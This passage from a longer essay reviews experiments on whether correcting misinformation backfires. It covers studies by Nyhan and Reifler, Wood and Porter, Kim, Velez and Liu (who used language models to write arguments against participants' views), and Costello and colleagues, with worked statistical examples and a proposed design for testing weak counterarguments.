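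The tax correction, that revenue had fallen from $2 trillion in 2000 to $1.8 trillion in 2003, was less decisive because supporters of the cuts could blame the 2001 recession. Nyhan and Reifler attribute both backfires to people arguing against unwelcome information and ending up with more points for their own side in mind than they had before. That could happen whether the message was good or bad.

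Nyhan and Reifler doubted that distrust of the media could explain the result, because a reader who distrusts a newspaper should ignore it. In the second round they named either the *New York Times* or Fox News as the source, and it made no detectable difference. But ignoring a source is the right response only if its statements are unrelated to the truth. A reader who thinks a newspaper tends to print corrections of true claims has a reason to believe a claim more after the newspaper corrects it. Nyhan and Reifler had no data on how much the students trusted what they read.

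### Fifty-two issues and a simpler question

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested how common the effect was. They showed people claims by politicians of both parties, on subjects such as abortion, gun violence and illegal immigration, and gave some participants an accurate correction. They used the same type of statistical model as Nyhan and Reifler, and similar scales, so that the results would be comparable.

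An early version of the work involved 8,100 people, according to Poynter (2016), the site of an American journalism institute. Iraq's weapons were the only issue in it that produced a backfire. When Wood and Porter asked about Iraq in simpler words, the backfire disappeared. They later reused the original mock story about Bush alongside new ones in the same style. The paper published in 2019 covers five experiments, more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and reports no correction that triggered a backfire.

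Some of their corrections answered the claims rather poorly. Wood and Porter asked a separate group of people to score, out of 100, how directly each correction addressed its claim. Mitt Romney had said that the United States was using a credit card issued by the Bank of China. The correction said that China held about 15% of American debt, and it scored 47.2. Paul Ryan had claimed that Barack Obama stood for an unlimited right to abortion. The correction said that the number of abortions had fallen during Obama's first term, which hardly bears on what Obama stood for.

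Wood and Porter recognised that a weak correction might suggest that the case against the claim is weak, which is how a Bayesian listener would reason about Richard. Yet the poorly matched corrections didn't backfire either. This is only indirect evidence about weak arguments, because the facts came from a survey, and readers had little reason to think someone was making the best case available.

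Nyhan has since accepted that the effect is rare. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he points out that the 2010 paper found it in only two of five studies, and that journalists and other researchers then treated it as the normal result of correcting anyone. After the 2010 paper, Nyhan and Reifler also worked with Wood and Porter to test a correction of a statement by Donald Trump about crime. It made people's beliefs more accurate whichever candidate they supported.

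A false belief can last for a decade without any correction having strengthened it. In a 2015 poll that Nyhan cites, 51% of Republicans still believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan argues that false beliefs last because corrections wear off, politicians keep repeating the claims, and few of the people who need a correction see one. For example, belief that Obama was born in the United States rose when he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, then fell back to its earlier level by 2012. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of the people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

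### How noise looks like backfire

Two features of these experiments make false alarms more likely: questions that people answer inconsistently, and comparisons within small groups.

Inconsistent answers can make a correction appear to backfire even when it lowers everyone's belief. Suppose people rate a false claim from 0 to 10, and each rating misses the person's real belief by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 points, all equally likely. A correction then lowers everyone's real belief by one point. A person's rating will still rise by two points or more if the second error is at least three points above the first, which happens in 3 of the 25 possible combinations. The correction would therefore appear to backfire for 12% of people. Without any correction, 24% of people's ratings would have risen by that much. If the errors were at most one point, the correction wouldn't appear to backfire for anyone.

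Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues tested whether corrections backfire in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022), using 21 false claims. In two experiments with 388 and 532 Americans, people rated the claims, and some then read a correction of each. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. In the first experiment, belief rose by two points or more in an average of 13% of people who read a correction and 24% of those who didn't. In the second, the averages were 14% and 25%. (The article prints the second pair the other way round, but its text gives the uncorrected group the higher rate.) No claim had a reliably higher rate with a correction than without.

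The backfire rate varied between claims, from about 5% to 32% in the corrected group of the first experiment. Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared it with each claim's reliability, which they measured as the correlation between the two ratings given by people who saw no corrections. Less reliable claims "backfired" more often. The correlations between reliability and backfire rate were −0.61 and −0.73, which account for 37% and 53% of the variation. One of the claims was that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is made mainly from meat. Americans who don't know Marmite are presumably guessing, and may guess differently three weeks later.

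The usual explanations fit the results less well. If backfire came from people defending their worldview, it should have been most common for claims they thought important or already believed strongly, but it wasn't. Unfamiliar claims did have higher backfire rates, but people also answered questions about them less consistently, and familiarity explained little more once the analysis accounted for that.

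Small groups can make a correction appear to backfire even if people answer only once, as in the 2010 experiments. Suppose a correction really lowers conservatives' agreement by 0.3 points on a 5-point scale, and their answers have a standard deviation of 1.2. With 14 conservatives who read the correction and 19 who didn't, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.42, so roughly one such experiment in four would show higher agreement among those who read the correction.

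Most of those rises would be too small to be statistically reliable, though, and fewer than 1 experiment in 200 would produce a reliable one. Chance alone therefore doesn't easily explain the 2010 results. Even if corrections had no effect on the group that tended to believe each claim, two or more of five tests would show a reliable backfire only about 0.6% of the time. That figure assumes one test per topic, chosen in advance. The probability is higher if researchers can look at several groups or questions, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that this kind of backfire has been reported only in subgroups, and not always the same ones. Alternatively, the students may really have reacted that way to those particular stories, though the later experiments make it unlikely that people generally do.

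### Can a correction spread the claim?

A correction usually has to repeat the claim it is correcting. Someone who reads that a vaccine will not alter their DNA may later remember only a link between vaccines and DNA. People are more likely to believe statements they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, rating false claims once was enough to make people who saw no corrections believe them slightly more the second time.

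Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, trace the worry about familiarity to an unpublished study of a flyer that set myths about the flu vaccine beside the facts. Half an hour after reading it, people misremembered many of the myths as facts, and their attitudes to the vaccine had become more negative. Partly because of this study, experts advised journalists and teachers to avoid repeating a myth when correcting it. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a failed attempt to reproduce a later finding of the same kind. The experiment added a leaflet that listed the myths, labelled as myths, without any facts. This correction was deliberately weak and, in theory, especially likely to backfire.

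A correction may be riskier for people who have never heard the claim. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, which reports three experiments with 1,156 people in total. One invented news report was about a Tokyo footballer whose club had left him out of an important match. Some people read that the reason was believed to be a failed drug test, some read only that it was not a failed drug test, and others read nothing about drugs.

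In the first experiment, 276 people answered open questions, such as what would make a good headline. Those who had read only the denial did not blame drugs reliably more often than those who had read nothing about them. The second experiment, with 604 people, used rating scales. The denial made people less inclined to accept the explanation it denied immediately after they read it, but a week later it had no effect in either direction. Any backfire from familiarity should have appeared by then, since people forget the details of a correction before they lose the sense of having heard the claim.

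The third experiment is closer to bad counterarguments, because Prike and colleagues chose some denials that readers would distrust. In one report, a city spokesperson said that the cost of a new sports arena had not caused the city's budget deficit. When asked open questions, people who had read such denials blamed the denied cause more often than people who hadn't. One participant reasoned that if officials said it wasn't the arena, it probably was. But the researchers found no backfire on rating scales. The open questions may have exaggerated the effect, because people who have read nothing about an arena will hardly ever name it, so any mention of it can only raise the number who blame it.

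The participant's suspicion could be reasonable, as Prike and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20% chance that the arena caused the deficit. If it did, there is an 80% chance that the spokesperson will deny it. If it didn't, the subject will probably not come up, and the chance of a denial is 20%. After the denial, the probability that the arena is to blame is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16), or 50%. If a newspaper had already accused the arena, the spokesperson would deny the accusation whether or not it was true, and the resident would learn almost nothing from the denial.

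### A dispute about an average

In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín averaged the results of experiments on correcting misinformation about science, and concluded that the corrections were, on average, unsuccessful. After they fixed some coding errors, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, and the range of plausible values included zero.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average combined how far a correction reduces a false belief with how much of the false belief remains afterwards, which Chan and Albarracín entered with a minus sign. Suppose people give a 10% chance to the claim that eating ants cures COVID, fake evidence raises this to 50%, and a correction lowers it to 30%. The correction undid half of the increase, but the average is zero because it removed 20 points and left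 20.

In *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, Simmons (2025) compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect. When Simmons analyzed the two effects separately, corrections reduced false beliefs by 0.48 standard deviations, and 0.39 standard deviations of the misinformation's effect remained.

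In their reply, Chan and Albarracin (2025) said they had wanted to know whether corrections eliminate a false belief, not just reduce it. Only 28% of the experiments measured both quantities, so combining them let the researchers use more of the evidence. They put the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 standard deviations, using a different statistical method from Simmons's. Even that may be too high, because they also found signs that researchers leave ineffective corrections unpublished.

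Their defence is reasonable, but the combined measure is a poor guide to backfire. If the correction in the ant example had lowered belief only from 50% to 40%, it would have removed 10 points and left 30, and the average would be −10. Chan and Albarracin describe a negative value as "a backfiring effect", yet this correction would have moved people in the right direction. The two sides also disagree about how many readers the original paper misled. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 later papers as citing it for evidence that corrections have little or no effect, while Chan and Albarracin counted six.

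Simmons goes further and advises against quoting even the separate averages, because the studies differ too much for their mean to be meaningful. That objection seems right about the exact size of the effect, but it matters less for backfire, because a single careful experiment in which a correction reliably strengthened a belief would be interesting whatever the average was.

### Information about trade that backfired repeatedly

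Alfaro, Chen and Chor (2026) report something close to a backfire effect in *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper. They ran survey experiments on samples of the American public between 2018 and 2022. Randomly chosen people read a short statement of a research finding, for example that trade adds jobs in the most productive industries or lowers prices for shoppers. People who read about these benefits became more likely to favour restrictions on trade.

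Random error is a poor explanation for the backfire that Alfaro and colleagues found, because it would have pushed opinion in different directions across surveys, and their results were consistent. The effect was not limited to a handful of students, although it was strongest among people who paid limited attention and among politically engaged Republicans. The main reasons for caution are that one team ran all the surveys and that they covered one subject, in years when the American government was in a trade dispute with China. By contrast, Guess and Coppock found no evidence of backlash in their three experiments.

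Alfaro and colleagues explain the result by "prior-biased" updating, in which people interpret new information in line with what they already believe. A statement about the benefits of trade reminds them of their worries about competition for jobs and about China, and those worries shape their answer. In an earlier version of the paper, Alfaro and colleagues concluded that information about benefits will keep backfiring unless it also deals with these worries.

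The surveys measured which policies people preferred, and information in favour of a policy can make people like it less even when they believe it. Suppose someone rates trade +2 for its effect on prices, with a weight of 0.7, and −3 for competition with China, with a weight of 0.3. Their attitude to trade is 1.4 − 0.9 = +0.5. They then read that trade lowers prices by more than they had thought, and raise the price rating to +3. But the statement also makes them think about China, whose weight rises to 0.6, while the weight of prices falls to 0.4. Their attitude is now 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6, so they oppose trade even though they accepted the information.

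The effect of bad news about trade supports this kind of explanation. In the same series of surveys, Alfaro and colleagues found that information linking trade to lost manufacturing jobs also raised support for trade restrictions. A person who became less confident that trade is good for the country both after hearing that it creates jobs and after hearing that it destroys them would be reasoning like Spee's witch-hunters. But if either statement just reminds them of a closed factory, they aren't making that mistake, though they may be giving the factory too much weight.

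## Arguments written by a language model against people's strongest views

Nyhan and Reifler's test for backfire among the conservatives who cared most about Iraq included only eight students. Later experiments were much larger, but researchers still chose the subject, and many people who answer questions about the minimum wage care little about it. Someone who thinks backfire occurs only with views that matter to people could object that these experiments didn't test that claim.

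*The Fairest Test*, an online essay by the political scientist Yamil Velez, describes his training at Stony Brook University under this theory. Two of its best-known researchers, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, reported in 2006 that students who read heated arguments on both sides of gun control and affirmative action came away with stronger attitudes. Velez's own studies of misinformation kept finding that people moved towards the evidence. He imagined Taber and Lodge objecting that the beliefs in his studies were not worth defending and that the information was not emotional enough. A fair test would have to ask each person what they cared about and then argue against their view. Writing thousands of these arguments by hand was impractical, but a language model could do it.

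### Five experiments on people's own causes

In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2025) used OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants typed a sentence about a political issue they cared deeply about and where they stood on it. The model turned the sentence into a survey question and wrote arguments about it. Participants named 66 different topics, and no topic accounted for more than a quarter of the answers. In the second experiment, 76% of people said they had held their view for more than four years, and average certainty was 96 out of 100, compared with 65 for an issue they followed without a strong opinion.

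Velez and Liu analysed responses from 1,782 people in their first experiment and 1,137 in their second. Each person commented on four one-sentence arguments, which all supported their view, all opposed it, or were split evenly. Half were told to judge whether the statements were true, and the other half were told not to worry about accuracy and to consider how the statements fitted their beliefs, which should have encouraged bias. People who read only opposing arguments never ended up reliably more extreme or more certain than people who read only supporting ones. The few reliable differences were in the opposite direction. In the second experiment, for example, people told to judge accuracy were 0.17 points less certain on a 9-point scale after four opposing arguments than after four supporting ones.

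Some of the opposing arguments were weak. When one participant wrote that Congress should address the cost of health care, the model replied that some solutions could be unpopular with voters and that addressing the cost could be expensive. In the second experiment, participants rated arguments against their own cause 2.7 points lower on a 7-point scale of strength than arguments for it. So people read arguments they thought were weak, against views they cared about, and did not become more certain of those views. Velez and Liu note that if people strengthen a view by coming up with objections to the other side, weak arguments should strengthen it most, because they are the easiest to answer.

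There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. In the first experiment, 71% of people had already chosen the highest certainty, so they had no room to become surer. Readers also saw the arguments as anonymous sentences, so they had no reason to think, as Richard's listener did, that these were the best opponents could offer.

In the third experiment, Velez and Liu recruited 2,000 people and had the model write a paragraph of passionate but civil disagreement. Compared with people who read an unrelated text, those who read the paragraph agreed with their own position 0.51 points less on a 7-point scale. Their certainty did not change. The drop was larger among people who knew more about politics, although the theory predicts that they would resist most.

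### When the argument is an attack

For the last two experiments, Velez and Liu told the model to write something emotionally charged that directly attacked what each participant had said. A participant who wanted free public universities read that the idea was absurd, that it devalued the sacrifices of people who had paid for their education, and that it was time to stop expecting handouts.

Velez and Liu also replaced the usual questions, because so many answers were already at the top of the scale. One new measure asked how willing people were to defend their position in situations such as a public interview, and the other, called attitude extremity, asked what sacrifices they would make for it. Fewer than 1% of people who read an unrelated text scored the maximum on extremity. The table shows how far each kind of message moved people on these 7-point scales, compared with an unrelated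 text.

| Experiment | Message | Willingness to defend the view | Willingness to bear costs for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2,017 people) | Hostile | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Fifth (1,922 people) | Civil | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Fifth (1,922 people) | Hostile | −0.02 | +0.20 |

The hostile message made people more willing to sacrifice for their view in both experiments, but more willing to defend it only in the fourth. The greater willingness to sacrifice is the best evidence in this research that arguing against someone can harden their view.

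The fifth experiment gives weaker evidence that the hostility was responsible. Only the hostile message had a reliable effect on willingness to bear costs, but the two messages' effects differ by only 0.11 points. If the groups were about the same size, the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.07, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The difference of 0.20 in willingness to defend the view is less likely to be due to chance, but it arose because the civil message softened people and the hostile one didn't change them. The evidence that insults prevent an argument from softening people is therefore better than the evidence that they make people more extreme than a civil argument would.

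Neither measure captures how likely people think they are to be right. After a stranger accuses them of wanting handouts, people may become more willing to fight for free tuition without thinking it a better idea than before. Velez and Liu suggest a process like this, in which people respond to aggression with aggression.

### Hostility or poor reasoning?

A hostile message may also be badly argued, since insults take up space that reasons could have filled. Velez and Liu print two replies to a participant who wanted to move money from defence to fighting pollution. Both said this would leave the country open to attack. The civil reply added that military spending provides jobs, and the hostile one added that throwing money at a global problem can't solve it. Neither argument is obviously better. But Velez and Liu compared the vocabulary of the two styles, not the quality of their reasoning,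 so the hostile messages may have been weaker on average. Separating the effect of hostility from the effect of weak reasoning would require messages that give the same reasons with and without the insults.

*Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) describes two experiments with 6,020 people in total. In the second, in August 2018, 4,506 people read an article for or against the Affordable Care Act, the American health law often called Obamacare, or an article about Greek debt. Some of the articles on the law were civil. Others made the same points but added insults, such as calling the Trump administration "irresponsible and despicable".

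Before reading, supporters of each party wrote briefly about either why they were dissatisfied with their own party or why they preferred it and disliked the other one. Writing about their preference widened the gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties by 6 to 7 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Kim treated a civil article paired with criticism of one's own party as the calm setting and every other combination as hostile.

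| Setting | Effect of evidence for one's own side | Effect of evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4 points | 6 points |
| Hostile | 7 points | 3 points |

All four effects, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, were in the direction the evidence supported. Hostility halved the effect of opposing evidence but did not reverse it. Democrats and Republicans ended up about 5 points further apart in the hostile settings than they would have been without an article, because they accepted evidence for their own side more readily. A researcher who measured only the gap between the parties might have mistaken this for backfire.

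Discounting an insulting article can be reasonable. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a law is good, and an article against it contains evidence that is twice as likely if the law is bad as if it is good. She also thinks that critics insult people 60% of the time when they are wrong and 40% of the time when they are right. Her confidence should fall to 57% if the article is civil, but only to 75% if it is insulting.

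That reasoning can't explain the effect of the writing task, because the article was the same whichever task people had done. Republicans who had criticised their own party became 6 points more favourable to the law after reading a civil article supporting it, while those who had written about disliking Democrats did not change their view. Kim compared people's responses with a simulation of unbiased Bayesians and found a close match in the calm setting but not in the hostile ones. One weakness is that everyone with a party did one of the two tasks, so criticising one's own party may have made people unusually open-minded. But people in Kim's first experiment, who did neither task, also changed their views in the direction of evidence against their side.

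It may matter that the insults in Kim's experiments were aimed at politicians, on a topic that was the same for everyone, while the model's text in Velez and Liu's experiments attacked each reader's own words about their own cause.

### Weak evidence against a party's position

Kim's first experiment tests bad arguments more directly by varying the quality of the evidence. In 2016, 1,514 people read an article claiming that the Affordable Care Act was raising health costs, an article claiming that it was restraining them, or an unrelated article. Each article on the law gave four pieces of evidence. The strong versions cited national research findings with noticeable differences, while the weak versions cited smaller differences, local figures or arguably irrelevant statistics. This measure of strength doesn't depend on what participants thought of the arguments.

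Kim found that evidence against a party's position reliably moved its supporters towards the evidence in all eight comparisons, including the four that used weak evidence. Kim had expected weak evidence to provoke more resistance because it is easier to dismiss, but it did not. Strong evidence moved people further, though the gap between the parties changed by about the same amount with either version. An additional experiment about which party handles the economy better gave the same result. Most of the effects had faded 80 days later, and the effects of evidence against people's own side faded no faster than those of evidence for it.

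These readers behaved as Bayesians should when they take weak evidence at face value. Unlike the students who read James's reference, they knew little about who wrote the text or what the writer left out. Many of them probably also cared less about the health law than Velez and Liu's participants cared about their chosen causes.

### Conspiracy theories and the arguments people had heard before

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested arguments against beliefs that people had chosen themselves and held strongly. American adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why, and a language model summarised the belief in a sentence. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that the sentence was true, before and after discussing the theory with a model that argued against it. Costello and colleagues had already found that such conversations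 reduce belief, and they designed this study to find out why.

Their first study, with 1,290 people, removed one feature at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. Describing the exchange as a debate made no detectable difference (belief fell by 11.9 points), though the debate contained no insults of the kind Velez and Liu used. The only change that mattered was telling the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. It then said that the theory was false and used analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking believers in a theory about the September 11 attacks to think of the victims. These conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the others, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

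A conversation without evidence is a weak counterargument by most standards, and on average it did not strengthen the belief. The study had no group that discussed something else, so the conversation itself may have had almost no effect. In the second study, people who talked about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs, still lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. Among the 33 people who heard no evidence and said the theory was very important to them, ratings fell by 1.6 points on average, but the plausible values ranged from a rise of 4.4 to a fall of 7.6. A modest backfire among the most committed is therefore possible.

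Before the conversation, the 903 participants in the second study also rated their agreement with the statement "The arguments I've heard against this belief were weak or unconvincing". Those who agreed more changed their minds less. The conversation lowered belief by 16.4 points compared with the unrelated conversation at one standard deviation below average agreement, and by 9.4 points at one standard deviation above. So people who had heard only poor arguments against their theory could still be persuaded by better ones.

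There is little evidence that the two groups differed. The Bayes factor was 0.84, which means the data were about as likely if earlier weak arguments made no difference as if they did. The p-value was 0.017, but this was one of twelve such tests, none planned in advance, and correcting for the number of tests raised it to 0.18. Even if none of the twelve factors mattered, twelve independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

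Even a solid difference would only be a correlation, because nobody assigned people to hear weak arguments. Costello and colleagues suggest several other explanations. Some people's theories may be closer to the truth, so the arguments against them really are weaker. Some people may dismiss all counterevidence and would call any argument weak. Others may have come across poor sources. The number of earlier arguments doesn't seem to have mattered, since people who had heard many objections and discussed the theory with opponents changed their minds about as much as everyone else.

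The difference in the study fits a habit of dismissing counterevidence better than it fits a Bayesian inference from bad arguments. Weak arguments might act as an accidental inoculation, like the objections that McGuire refuted for his students, if people become surer of a theory because its critics argue badly. But a good argument should then move those people further than it moves others who are equally sure, because it would both count against the theory and show that a good case had existed all along, whereas the study found a difference in the opposite direction.

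### What a direct test would need

No published experiment seems to have compared weak arguments, strong arguments and no argument against people's own core views. Several come close.

| Experiment | Participants chose the topic | Researchers varied the quality of the case | Some people read or heard no argument on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and Liu, third to fifth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kim, first | No | Yes | Yes |
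| Costello and colleagues, first | Yes | Yes | No |
| Costello and colleagues, second | Yes | No | Yes |

In the preprint *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), a language model asked people for a deeply held attitude and a belief central to it, then wrote a factual argument against that belief, against a less central one, or against neither. The arguments weakened the beliefs for at least a week, and arguments against the central belief changed the attitude more than arguments against the less central one. Researchers could adapt this design to study bad counterarguments by having the model write poor arguments as well as good ones.

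The two arguments would need the same length and civil tone, so that they differed only in quality. People from both sides of the issue should rate the arguments beforehand, to balance the political bias that Hedrih describes. Participants should say how likely their view is to be right and, separately, how certain they are of it, on scales that leave room for both ratings to rise.

The experiment would also have to vary where the argument came from, to test whether participants became more confident because they inferred something from its weakness or because they enjoyed an easy win. Some participants would be told that it was the best argument well-informed opponents could produce, and others that a computer had picked it at random from a long list.

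Such effects are probably small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers need about 1,570 people in each group. A study that combines two levels of argument quality with two sources, and adds a group that reads no argument, has five groups. It would need about 7,850 people, fewer than Wood and Porter recruited to look for backfire.
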